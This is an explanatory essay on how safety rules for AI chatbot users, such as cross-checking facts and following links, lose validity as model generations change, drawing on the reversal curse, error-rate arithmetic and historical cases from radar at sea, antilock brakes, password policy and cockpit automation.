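# How Long Safety Rules for AI Users Stay Valid as Models Change

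## What a safety rule for AI users assumes

A user-side safety practice is a rule that the user of a tool follows to avoid harm from the tool's errors. Examples include a driver glancing over a shoulder before changing lanes, whatever the mirror shows, and a student opening each article that a chatbot has cited to check that it exists. Makers also add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, which work whether or not the user does anything, but a user-side practice works only if the user knows the rule, remembers it at the right moment and takes the time to follow it.

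Drivers glance over their shoulders because mirrors leave a blind spot, which stays in the same place for the life of the car. The weaknesses of AI chatbots are less stable because developers replace the underlying models every few months, often under the same product name. Each released version that replaces an earlier one is a new model generation. Someone who learned in spring where a chatbot tends to go wrong may be using a different model by autumn.

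That person learned which errors the model makes, how often, on which tasks, and how visible they are. A new generation can have a lower error rate and still be worse for a particular user, if the remaining errors fall on that user's work or look more like right answers. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026), a paper on education reform, describes part of this with the common phrase "jagged frontier". A model may do one task well and get a very similar one wrong, and the boundary between them changes with every release. The paper contrasts AI tools with classroom clickers, the handheld devices students use to answer quiz questions. A school that adopts clickers can expect to use the same device throughout a reform, whereas findings about a specific AI tool may be out of date before a journal publishes them.

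### Seven rules from July 2026

*The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* (2026), published by the Australian nonprofit research body Gradient Institute, is a fair sample of what the public now hears. Gradient Institute (2026) explains in *Your July 2026 Gradient Brief* that it had looked for a guide for ordinary people that was rigorous, backed by evidence and independent of AI vendors, and had found none. The guide's core advice is mainstream. In *(TLP:CLEAR) SANS OUCH! Newsletter Encourages Safe and Thoughtful AI Use*, WaterISAC (2026) summarises a newsletter published at about the same time by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. It told readers to be careful what they enter, verify outputs and keep using their own judgment.

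Every safety rule for AI users has a trigger (when to act), an action, and an assumption about how things go wrong. Gradient Institute gives reasons for its advice, so its assumptions are easy to identify.

| Rule | Trigger | Action | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check facts | An answer contains a claim, number or name that matters | Look it up in a trusted source | The model sounds equally confident when it is wrong |
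| Follow the links | The user is researching with AI | Ask for sources, open them, see whether they support the claim | Models cite sources that do not exist or do not fit |
| Do not let the chatbot fact-check itself | The user wants to confirm an answer | Check somewhere else | A second answer can repeat the errors of the first |
| Ask from the opposing side | The user wants advice or an opinion | Put the question again with the opposite slant | The model tends to agree with whoever is asking |
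| Take high-stakes matters to a person | The question is medical, legal, financial or about safety | Consult a qualified expert | Errors can be costly, and the AI has no duty of care |
| Mind what you share | The chat would include private or confidential details | Leave them out unless the vendor's terms are acceptable | The vendor may keep the data, train on it or lose it in a breach |
| Confirm odd requests by another channel | A message or call asks for something unusual, however genuine it seems | Contact the person through a known number or official site | AI can fake a voice, a face or a letter convincingly |

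The rules in the last two rows have little to do with a chatbot's mistakes. The need for caution about private details depends on a company's terms and security, which can stay the same when a new model arrives. Confirming an odd request protects against other people's use of AI, so that rule applies equally to somebody who has never used a chatbot.

The other rows each assume two separate things, that the error happens often enough to be worth looking for and that the action catches it. For example, a user might follow links only to confirm that each page exists. That check would be unnecessary if models stopped inventing sources, and it would miss the error if they began to cite real pages that almost support the claim. Gradient Institute guards against this by telling readers to check that the source supports the claim as well as that it exists, which takes longer but assumes less about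 the kind of error models make.

The condition that triggers a check also contains assumptions, and people often set their own. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes. That figure is probably high, since people tend to overstate habits they think they ought to have. 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they already know. This trigger assumes that errors are visible, and Kelley and colleagues warn that it leads people to skip the check when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot. Other respondents had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew, which is reasonable if that trust was based on answers they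 had really checked.

### What happens to a rule when the tool changes

When a new model generation replaces an old one, a rule can stay valid, become a cost without benefit, or mislead.

The rule to call back on a known number does not depend on how good a fake voice is, so it stays valid as voice cloning improves. Better cloning also gives people more reason to follow it.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) gives the clearest example of a burden without benefit. It describes six weeks with a private collection of files that three AI agents edited daily. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files, over many steps.) When an agent made a mistake that could plausibly recur, the owner added a written rule or an automatic check to prevent it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi later tested whether five of these fixes still did anything. For each fix, he recreated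 the files as they stood just before it, made a second copy with only that fix added, and gave the original task to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times in each copy. The agent finished four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the old failure did not appear with or without the fix. In the fourth, the agent had to add a new instruction file and then correct the file counts in the documentation. It forgot the counts when the check was missing, and the check stopped the mistake every time it was present.

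This is one person's repository, and three runs are few: a failure that occurs one time in five would be absent from all three about half the time. The model upgrade may not be the whole explanation either, because one of the written rules, about estimating how long a task will take, also failed to change the behaviour of an older model that still had the problem. Even so, the failure is absent both when a rule is preventing it and when the rule is no longer needed. The only way to tell which is the case is to remove the rule and see whether the failure returns.

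Old advice taught people to recognise scam messages by their bad spelling and generic greetings. Gradient Institute now warns that these cues are no longer reliable, because AI writes clean and convincing text. Someone who still looks for spelling mistakes may trust a fraudulent message because it has none, when they might have stayed wary without the advice.

Some tests of what people know about AI also contain outdated assumptions. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) reviewed the questions in one such test and found two based on assumptions that were no longer true, one that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems and the other that they are better at understanding irony. Someone who had studied for that test would have been wrong about which AI answers to check.

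### Counting the errors that get through

An escaped error is an error that the user's check does not catch. The number of them follows from three quantities:

escaped errors = answers × error rate × (1 − share caught)

A more accurate model can leave more errors in its user's finished work. In an example with invented numbers, a user spends a minute reading each of 1,000 answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time. Many of the 100 errors are glaring, and the user catches 90 and misses 10. A newer model is wrong only 2% of the time, but its 20 errors are plausible, and people are also worse at noticing rare errors. Spending the same minute on each answer, the user now catches 6 errors and misses 14.

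Catching each error also takes longer now. The reading takes 1,000 minutes with either model, but it caught 90 errors with the old one (about 11 minutes per error) and catches 6 with the new one (about 167 minutes per error).

For fewer errors to escape than before, the user would have to catch more than half of the 20. In general, when the error rate falls fivefold, the gain is gone once the share of errors that the user misses has grown fivefold. In the example that share grew sevenfold, from 10% to 70%. The quick read still helps, since without it all 20 errors would escape, but catching six errors in 1,000 minutes is a poor use of time, and that is part of the case against telling people to verify everything.

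The formula counts all errors equally. A model that no longer garbles dates but still gets drug doses wrong would score well on this count even if its errors were dangerous in a hospital, so a fuller measure would weight each escaped error by the harm it does. The formula also leaves out how much users rely on the answers. A user who treats answers as rough drafts and rewrites them may never act on an escaped error, while one who pastes answers straight into contracts acts on all of them. Suppose the person in the example acted on half of the old model's answers and then, encouraged by the new model's record, on all of the new model's. The number of escaped errors they acted on would rise from about 5 to 14.

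### The reversal curse

How quickly a documented weakness can fade is easiest to see in a case that researchers measured more than once. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models that had learned a fact in the form "A is B" could not work out that "B is A". They gave versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further training on invented facts, such as a sentence stating that the composer of a made-up work is Uriah Hawthorne. On facts it had seen only in that order, from description to name, the largest version got 96.7% of questions right when they ran in the same direction and 0.1% when they ran from name to description. Extra paraphrases, bigger models and other model families made no difference.

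The weakness seemed to show in ordinary use. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Across 1,000 celebrities, it named a parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues asked ten times and counted one right answer as a success. The failure disappeared when the fact was in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model.

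A careful user in 2023 could have drawn two rules from this. The first is to ask a question in reverse before concluding that the chatbot does not know the fact, and the second is to paste in the page that contains it.

By early 2026 the advice to ask from the other end was no longer much use. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among the facts it had demonstrably stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the order was reversed. That was with "thinking" switched off, so the model answered without first writing out intermediate steps. With thinking on, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. This test differs from the one with celebrities' parents, so the 74% cannot be compared directly with the earlier 33%. Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed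 questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple choice. The models could recognise the link between the two names but often could not produce it unprompted. This suggests that they had trouble retrieving the fact, which explains why extra steps before answering help.

Whether asking twice is worthwhile therefore depends on a setting that many users never look at. The general explanation given to the public does not help them much here. Gradient Institute tells readers that a chatbot writes one word at a time and picks words that fit together, regardless of whether the result is true. Because that describes a model's thinking steps as well as its answers, readers could not work out from it that the thinking steps would nearly close the gap.

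The reversal curse also still appears in training. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) further trained a small model, with one billion parameters, on facts in one direction only, and it answered almost none of the reversed questions correctly. Adding trivial sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data raised its success rate to 50%. So a company that trains a small model on its own staff directory could still run into the failure seen in 2023, while its employees would have trouble reproducing it in a commercial chatbot with thinking switched on.

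## How sailors, drivers and computer users had their rules rewritten, 1940s to 2025

Researchers documented the reversal curse in 2023 and reported its decline by early 2026. Ships' officers, drivers and office workers used tools that changed more slowly, and corrections took longer to reach them. Records from courts, insurers and government agencies are detailed enough to trace three of these groups' safety rules from the years when each rule worked to the year it was rewritten.

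### Radar and speed in fog

Long before radar, the international collision rules told ships in fog to go at a "moderate speed". An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in January 1957 gives the working definition as a speed at which a ship can stop within half the distance its crew can see. If two ships meet head-on and both obey, both stop before they touch. This was a demanding rule, as stopping distances in *Collision at Sea in Fog* (1963), by the retired naval captain F. J. Wylie, show. An 18,000-ton tanker with its engines full astern needed a mile to stop from 15 knots and a quarter of a mile from 7. With visibility of half a mile, it could therefore go no faster than 7 knots.

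Rule-makers had written the collision rules for vessels in sight of one another, according to *Amending the Collision Regulations* (1960). Radar came into general use on merchant ships after the Second World War, and it could show another ship 15 miles off in thick fog. *Collision Avoidance at Sea in the Mid-20th Century* (2012) describes shipmasters who distrusted radar and thought it a distraction from keeping watch. Others could reason that full speed counted as moderate because they could now see for 15 miles.

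The collision rules that governments agreed in 1948 did not mention radar, according to *Collision Avoidance at Sea, with Special Reference to Radar and Radio-Telephony* (1972), because so little was known about the equipment. The same conference adopted a separate recommendation, which stated that having radar did not relieve a ship of its duty to obey the rules. This was correct, but it did not tell officers what to do about an echo on the screen. *Radar and the Collision Regulations* (1959) reports that navigators found no constructive guidance in the recommendation and that accidents multiplied.

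An English court dealt with one of the first such collisions in 1948. According to the summary in Lloyd's Law Reports (1948), the steamship *Southport* was in fog in the English Channel when she picked up the *Finnborg* by radar at about seven miles. The *Southport*'s officers concluded that the other ship was on an opposite course and would pass safely. They altered course by 10 degrees when the ships were three miles apart, and the ships collided.

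Officials were slow to see a pattern. In June 1956 a British minister told Parliament that large ships had been in 16 fog collisions in the Channel and North Sea in two years, counting only those that involved a British ship (Hansard, 1956). At least one ship had radar in 11 of the 16, but the minister thought excessive speed might have played a part in only two.

Six weeks later, on the night of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner *Andrea Doria* was approaching New York with 1,706 people on board. According to PBS's *Andrea Doria*, the ship had been in fog since mid-afternoon, but Captain Piero Calamai had reduced speed only a little because he had a schedule to keep and expected his radar to warn him in time. At about 10:45 p.m. the radar showed a ship 17 nautical miles away, almost dead ahead and slightly to the right. This was the *Stockholm*, outward bound in clear moonlight. Calamai decided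 to pass with the other ship on his right, against the usual practice. Nobody on his bridge plotted the echo by marking its position at intervals to work out the other ship's course. The officer on the *Stockholm* did plot, and concluded that the oncoming ship was slightly to his left.

The ships were closing at about 40 knots, so they had about 25 minutes from the first radar echo. With three and a half miles left, Calamai turned four degrees to the left to widen the gap. The two crews saw each other's lights at about two miles, three minutes before impact. The *Stockholm* turned right, the *Andrea Doria* turned hard left, and the *Stockholm*'s bow cut into the *Andrea Doria*'s side. The collision killed 46 people from the *Andrea Doria* and five from the *Stockholm*.

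People still disagree about which ship's officers were wrong. PBS's *The Crash of the Andrea Doria and the Stockholm* favours naval engineer John Carrothers's conclusion that the *Stockholm*'s officer thought his radar was on its 15-mile scale when it was on the 5-mile one. Professional Mariner prefers an account in which radar error and the swinging of the *Stockholm*'s bow made the *Andrea Doria* appear on the wrong side. In either case, an officer drew a firm conclusion from a few radar readings while his ship was moving too fast for him to correct it in time.

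Radar was only part of the reason ships went fast in fog. The Naval Institute's contributor had made some 200 Atlantic crossings, mostly as an engineering officer on liners and mostly before radar, and could not remember his ship ever slowing down for fog in the open sea. Companies published arrival times up to a year ahead and wanted explanations from captains who were late. The moderate-speed rule was therefore already weak on the fast passenger routes, and radar gave captains a better excuse for ignoring it.

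Radar also made a new kind of mistake possible. Wylie examined 16 well-documented fog collisions, and in 11 of them both ships were using radar. Nearly half the ships kept full or nearly full speed until the collision or just before it, and only one or two kept even a simple timed record of the other ship's distance and direction. Because he looked only at collisions, his figures cannot show whether radar made them more frequent.

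He describes a habit called the "cumulative turn", a series of small course changes. In his worked example, based on two or three real collisions, a ship's crew sees another ship on their left at 15.4 miles and turns slightly to the right four times in 36 minutes. After these turns the other ship appears 14½, 18½, 22 and 29 degrees to the left of the bow, so the gap seems to be widening. Most of that change comes from the crew's own turns. The compass bearing, which the turns do not affect, moves only from 107½ to 114 degrees while the distance falls to 3.8 miles. A shrinking distance with a nearly constant compass bearing is the classic sign of a collision course. If the crew had held course and speed, the ships would have passed 1.6 miles apart.

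British, French and German navigation societies agreed in June 1957 to study changes to the rules. Their working group formed in January 1958, according to its report, *Radar and the Collision Regulations*. One proposal from the period, printed alongside Jakobsson and Lagerwall's contribution to *Radar and the Collision Regulations*, would have let ships with adequate radar go at a "proper speed" even in fog, provided that small craft carried reflectors so they would show up on the screen.

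The 1960 London conference instead kept the moderate-speed rule and added an annex of eight recommendations on radar (*Final Act of the International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea*, printed in the Dutch treaty series, 1961). The first warns against assumptions based on scanty information. The second points out that radar may miss small vessels and icebergs, and that a radar echo may be a reason to go slower than a captain without radar would. The annex also advises against a series of small course changes. The U.S. Coast Guard (1960) explained that these principles came from analyses of past collisions involving radar. It also required the deck officers of radar-equipped American ships over 300 tons to qualify as radar observers by May 1962.

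*Collision at Sea despite Radar* attributed these accidents both to failure to get the most out of the equipment and to the new problems of how to act on radar information in fog. A course could teach plotting, but an officer who plotted well still needed a rule for which way to turn.

The 1960 rules came into force on 1 September 1965, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record, *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea*. Governments adopted a fuller revision in 1972, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Marine Safety Council* (1973) printed a near-final text. Three of its rules absorbed the lessons of radar:

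- Rule 6 requires a safe speed at all times, in clear weather as well as fog. Ships with working radar must also consider its limitations, the range scale in use, and the chance that it will miss small vessels or ice.
- Rule 7 requires proper use of radar on any ship that has it, including long-range scanning and plotting or an equivalent. It forbids assumptions based on "scanty information, especially scanty radar information".
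- Rule 19 covers ships that cannot see each other. A ship that detects another by radar alone must act in ample time and, so far as possible, avoid turning left for a vessel ahead, unless she is overtaking it. Calamai's four-degree turn was to the left.

These rules came into force in 1977 and are still the law. Likumi.lv's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* lists amendments from 1981 to 2001, and IAPH's summary, *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea*, quotes the warning about scanty radar information as current. Since 1977, computers that track radar echoes and calculate how close ships will pass have replaced plotting by hand, and ships have begun to broadcast their identity and position by radio.

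The wording has most likely lasted because it describes a fault in the officer's evidence and does not depend on how a particular device works. A tracking computer takes time to settle on an estimate of another ship's course, so an officer who acts on its first figure is still acting on scanty information. The duty to use "all available means" covers new instruments without amendment. More specific instructions became outdated sooner. The 1960 rules required a ship that heard a fog signal ahead to stop her engines, while the 1972 rules instead required her to slow to the minimum speed at which she could still steer.

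The general wording does not specify how many observations are enough, so a court or an investigator often decides that after the collision. The rule also has not ended the behaviour it addresses. Professional Mariner lists failure to act early among the tendencies from 1956 that persist today.

### Antilock brakes and the pumped pedal

Driving instructors used to teach people to pump the brakes on a slippery road, pressing and releasing the pedal several times. A tyre grips best when it turns slightly slower than the car is moving, typically by 10 to 20%. If the driver presses too hard, the wheel locks and the tyre slides. A sliding tyre usually grips less on wet roads, and it cannot steer because the friction on it only opposes the car's motion. Releasing the pedal lets the wheel turn again. Few drivers could hold the pressure just below the point where the wheels locked, so pumping was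 a good approximation.

An antilock braking system pumps the brakes for the driver. A sensor measures the speed of each wheel, and a computer detects when a wheel is slowing much faster than the car could. The system then closes a valve to hold the brake pressure, opens another to release some of it, and restores the pressure once the wheel has regained speed. This cycle can repeat more than ten times a second. Each time a driver pumps the pedal, the pressure falls at all the wheels, including those that were gripping well, and the car rolls on with little braking. Drivers feel the system's cycle as a shudder in the pedal, and some mistook it for a fault and lifted their foot.

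Mercedes-Benz and Bosch introduced the modern electronic antilock braking system in 1978, and it became common on ordinary American cars around 1990. Engineers expected a large benefit because the brakes performed so well on test tracks. In 1994 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which American insurers fund, compared cars that had antilock brakes to the same models from the year before the brakes became standard. It found no reduction in the frequency or cost of collision claims.

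Charles Kahane of the US road safety agency NHTSA found mixed results for antilock brakes in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (1994). Cars with the brakes had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads and 27% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Farmer, Lund and colleagues (1997), in *Fatal Crashes of Passenger Vehicles Before and After Adding Antilock Braking Systems*, likewise found little overall effect on fatal crashes, though cars with antilock brakes were less likely to be in crashes that killed people outside the car and more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants.

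One obvious possible explanation was that drivers were pumping the brake pedal. Williams and Wells (1994), in *Driver Experience with Antilock Brake Systems*, interviewed owners of cars with the system. More than half of those in North Carolina and more than 40% in Wisconsin wrongly believed that they should pump the pedal. But the interviews did not measure what drivers do in an emergency, and pumping would explain a lack of benefit more easily than an increase in cars leaving the road.

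Some researchers thought that drivers had cancelled out the extra safety by taking more risks. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?*, studied a Munich taxi fleet in which some cars had antilock brakes and the rest were otherwise identical. The two groups crashed about equally often, and observers riding as passengers, who did not know which cars had the system, recorded sharper cornering and shorter gaps in those that did. Others suspected panic steering. A driver who braked and steered hard with ordinary brakes slid straight on, but with antilock brakes the car still turned and could leave the road. NHTSA tested this in the late 1990s by staging sudden hazards for ordinary drivers on a track and in a simulator. Many braked and steered at once, sometimes excessively, but this rarely took them off the road. The agency never fully explained the run-off-road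 crashes.

In the mid-1990s the advice changed, and safety campaigns taught drivers of cars with antilock brakes to press hard, keep pressing and steer, which one American group shortened to "stomp, stay and steer". The new rule had an exception on loose gravel, where antilock brakes lengthened stopping distances by about 27% on NHTSA's test tracks, because a locked wheel digs in and piles up stones in front of it. Pumping also remained correct in older cars, so someone who drove an old car to work and a rented one with antilock brakes on holiday had to remember which rule applied. Airline crews already had a similar difficulty with cockpits that behaved differently in different settings.

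Farmer (2001), in *New Evidence Concerning Fatal Crashes of Passenger Vehicles Before and After Adding Antilock Braking Systems*, repeated the earlier comparison using crashes from 1996 to 1998. Cars with antilock brakes were no longer more likely than cars without them to be in crashes that killed their own occupants. The timing fits drivers learning the new rule, but the cars had also grown older and changed hands, so the comparison cannot show whether learning caused the improvement.

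The longest-term evidence comes from Kahane and Dang (2009) of NHTSA, in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*. They estimated that antilock brakes cut all crash involvements by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13% and those with other vehicles on wet roads by 12%, while fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%. So years of following the correct rule still did not produce the savings in lives that engineers had expected. Much of the remedy came from electronic stability control, which uses the antilock hardware to brake individual wheels and stop a skid, and which greatly reduces run-off-road crashes. The United States has required it on new cars since the 2012 model year.

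### Passwords

Passwords hardly changed as a tool, since people still typed a string of characters into a box. But the attackers changed, and so did the users, partly in response to the rule itself.

The reasoning behind complicated, frequently changed passwords goes back at least to the US Department of Defense's *Password Management Guideline* (1985). It estimated the chance that an attacker guesses a password as

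P = L × R ÷ S

where L is how long the password stays in use, R is the number of guesses the attacker can make in a given time, and S is the number of possible passwords. Eight lowercase letters give about 209 billion possibilities. Someone who tries ten guesses a minute at a login screen for a year makes about 5.3 million attempts, so the chance of success is about 1 in 40,000. Halving the password's lifetime halves the risk. Allowing all 94 characters on the keyboard multiplies S by about 29,000.

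The formula holds if people choose their passwords at random and attackers have to guess slowly. Bill Burr, a manager at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), knew that people do not choose at random. In 2003 he worked on an appendix to the agency's *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, published in June 2004. The appendix estimated that a typical eight-character password made up by a person had 18 bits of strength, equivalent to about 260,000 equally likely passwords. It added six bits, or 64 times as many guesses, if a rule required capitals and non-alphabetic characters. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he had wanted data on real passwords, had found very little, and had relied on a paper from the 1980s. Organisations turned the guidance into the familiar demand for a capital, a digit and a symbol, usually combined with a forced change every 90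 days.

People met these demands in predictable ways. They put the capital first and the digit and exclamation mark at the end, and when the password expired they raised the digit by one. Attackers who know these habits try "Password1!" long before they try a random string. Researchers could measure the habits once large collections of real passwords became available, above all the 32 million that hackers took from the company RockYou in 2009. Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies by Attacking Large Sets of Revealed Passwords*, ran cracking programs against such lists and concluded that NIST's estimates of password strength in bits were not a valid measure of how well a password rule resists attack.

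The best evidence on forced changes came from the University of North Carolina, which made people choose a new password every three months. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) collected successive passwords from about 7,700 old accounts and wrote a program that guessed each new password by making small changes to an earlier one. The program guessed 17% of the new passwords in fewer than five tries, few enough to avoid a lockout at a login screen. With unlimited guesses against a stolen password file, it broke 41% in about three seconds each. The sample came from one university and included only accounts for which the researchers had already cracked an earlier password. Those accounts are the relevant ones, however, because changing a password is meant to shut out someone who has the old one.

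Stolen files also undermined the other half of the formula. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, and an attacker who copies the file can test guesses on his own computer with no login screen to slow him down. If the site has used a weak scrambling method, graphics cards can make ten billion guesses a second, enough to try every eight-character password a keyboard can produce in about a week. Changing passwords every 90 days does nothing against that, while making them longer helps much more and is easier on users. Komanduri, Shay and colleagues (2011), in *Of Passwords and People*, asked 5,000 participants to create passwords under different rules. Passwords that only had to reach 16 characters were harder to predict than eight-character passwords that had to include every type of character, and participants found them easier to create.

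In June 2017 NIST reversed its position and said that sites should not require mixtures of characters or periodic password changes. Sites had to demand a new password when there was evidence that someone had stolen the old one, and they had to reject any that appeared on lists of common or leaked passwords. Burr told the *Journal* that he regretted much of what he had done. The 2025 revision changed "should not" to "shall not" on both points, which in NIST's vocabulary turns a recommendation into a prohibition. It also raised the minimum length to 15 characters for passwords used alone and kept it at eight for those used with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

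The old rule remains in some places even though the official text has changed. The payment card industry's security standard still accepts changing the password every 90 days as one way to protect accounts that rely on a password alone, so an employee can encounter both policies in the same week.

### The delays compared

The length of each delay depends on the starting date. For radar and antilock brakes, the table counts from when the new equipment came into general use. No single change of tool marks the start for passwords, so the table counts from the publication of the old advice. These delays were tolerable for equipment that lasted decades, but the professions now writing guidance on AI models have a few months between releases.

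| Old rule | Hidden assumption | Trigger for revision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fog, go slowly enough to stop within half the visible distance | Crews learn of other ships by sight or sound | Repeated collisions between ships using radar, including the *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* | About 15 years to the 1960 recommendations, 27 to the 1972 rules and 32 until those came into force |
| Pump the brakes on a slippery road | The driver's foot controls the brake pressure at the wheels | Insurance and crash studies that found little benefit, and surveys showing that owners still meant to pump | About 5 years in the US, or some 17 from the first cars with the system |
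| Mix character types and change passwords regularly | People choose unpredictably and attackers guess slowly | Leaked passwords that let researchers measure users' habits | 13 years, of which 7 came after the main studies |

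## Cockpit automation and the problem of changed modes, 1980s to 2022

A driver who moved between an old car and one with antilock brakes needed two rules, but she could see which car she was in. Airline pilots faced the same problem inside a single cockpit. Airliners of the 1980s, such as the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737-300, had computers that could fly most of a route, and crews controlled them by choosing among modes. A mode is a setting or state that changes how a tool responds to the same input. A mode error is doing something that would be right in one mode while the tool is in another. Typing with the caps lock on is a harmless example because the typist sees the wrong letters and deletes them, but in an aircraft the result can take longer to notice.

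### Air Inter 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain about ten nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation (1993), which the French transport ministry set up, spent almost two years working out why the aircraft had descended so steeply.

The pilots set a descent with one knob and one small window, which served two modes. The window showed an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode and a rate in hundreds of feet per minute in vertical speed mode. The captain had told his co-pilot that the descent would be at 3.3 degrees, which the window would have shown as "-3.3". According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the same window showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

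Trigonometry links the two quantities:

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

At a ground speed of 170 knots, the intended 3.3-degree descent would have been about 990 feet per minute, falling to about 800 as the aircraft slowed to its landing speed. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute at 170 knots is an angle of about 11 degrees. The aircraft left 5,000 feet and struck the mountain at 2,620 feet about 45 seconds later. At 3.3 degrees it would have lost about 750 feet in that time and passed about 1,600 feet above the crash site.

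The flight recorder did not store the active mode, so the investigators simulated the descent in both vertical speed mode and angle mode. In angle mode, even the steepest possible setting, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent about 200 feet per minute slower than the recorded one, though the autopilot normally holds its target to within 50 feet per minute. The recorder also showed a small jolt at about 2,250 feet per minute, when the autopilot began to ease the aircraft towards its target rate. The simulation placed this jolt at about the same rate in vertical speed mode, but at about 1,965 feet per minute in angle mode.

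The reason for the wrong setting is less certain. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls a misunderstanding over the mode, or a wrongly entered number, "quite probable" and a fault in the panel "very improbable". In either case, the crew had about 45 seconds to notice that they were descending four times too fast. Air traffic control had left them with a rushed turn, and both men were watching the aircraft's alignment with the runway. They skipped many required spoken checks, including the comparison of height with distance that this type of approach calls for.

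Pilots have a rule of thumb that would have exposed the error. For a three-degree descent, they multiply the ground speed in knots by five to get the descent rate in feet per minute. At 170 knots that is 850 feet per minute, far below 3,300. The rule is based on geometry, so it works in any aircraft and any mode, but the pilot has to look at the rate and do the calculation. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61, and neither had flown a highly automated aircraft before.

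The correction was quick compared with those for radar and antilock brakes. Within a month the French authorities had warned airlines that crews could confuse the two modes, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Steps Taken and Additional Recommendations* (1993). By April 1992 Air Inter had stopped pairing two pilots who were both new to the A320, which for most meant fewer than 300 hours on it. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speeds with all four digits, as in "-3300". The two numbers then looked different even to pilots who had forgotten the warning or never read it.

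Testing before the aircraft entered service had not found the problem. Test and certification pilots flew 50 flights and 20 simulator sessions with deliberately difficult scenarios. Observers recorded 97 errors and attributed none to confusing modes. In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation asked for better ways to predict what ordinary users would do with a new design. Reports from daily flying were not a dependable substitute, because crews cannot report mode errors they never notice. The Commission (1993) concluded that only systematic analysis of recorded flight data would reveal such cases.

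Air Inter had also held on too long to an old judgement about another tool, the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain. The United States required the system from 1975, and accidents in which American crews flew a working aircraft into the ground fell from 2.8 a year to between none and two. French tests of early versions in the mid-1970s produced many false alarms, so France left the system optional and Air Inter did without it. The makers improved the system and Air Inter began buying it, but by 1992 the airline had not installed any on its A320s.

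### Surprises in the cockpit

To learn how often pilots lost track of the automation on flights that ended safely, Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline who flew the Boeing 737-300 (Sarter and Woods 1993, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). They asked the pilots to describe times when the flight management system, the computer that follows a programmed route, had surprised them. Many of the 135 who replied described changes they had not commanded. For example, if a pilot sets a rate of climb that would make the aircraft too slow, the system switches to another mode to protect the speed, and the rate changes abruptly. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes like this. Another 38 concerned the automatic control of climbs and descents, whose calculations pilots could not follow.

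Another 54 reports were about rejected entries. The fleet used three slightly different versions of the software, and the correct way to enter an altitude limit differed between them. A pilot who typed it as he had in another aircraft got the message "Invalid Entry", which did not show the right format. This often happened under time pressure and sometimes contributed to the aircraft breaking an altitude limit. The pilots had learned a correct procedure but could not easily see which version they were using.

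Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 and found the same difficulties late in their training. Finally, they tested 20 pilots, one at a time, on an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and six were finishing their conversion course.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any given routine task, such as changing the route. They did much worse in unusual situations. When asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Below 64 knots the autothrottle pushes the power levers forward again after the pilot has pulled them back. Only four gave the complete procedure at once, and one of them did not know the reason for it. When asked how to leave the automatic approach mode quickly if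 a controller ordered a turn, 14 proposed at least one method that would not have worked. When the researchers removed the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the signal's indicator had vanished.

The survey covered one airline, and pilots who had experienced these events were probably more likely to reply, so it cannot show how common the events were. The simulator study tested pilots alone, without the colleague who might have caught the mistake, and they described aborting the take-off instead of doing it. Some protested that they would simply have held the levers back. But one pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this," and the study revealed gaps that a survey would miss because the pilots were unaware of them.

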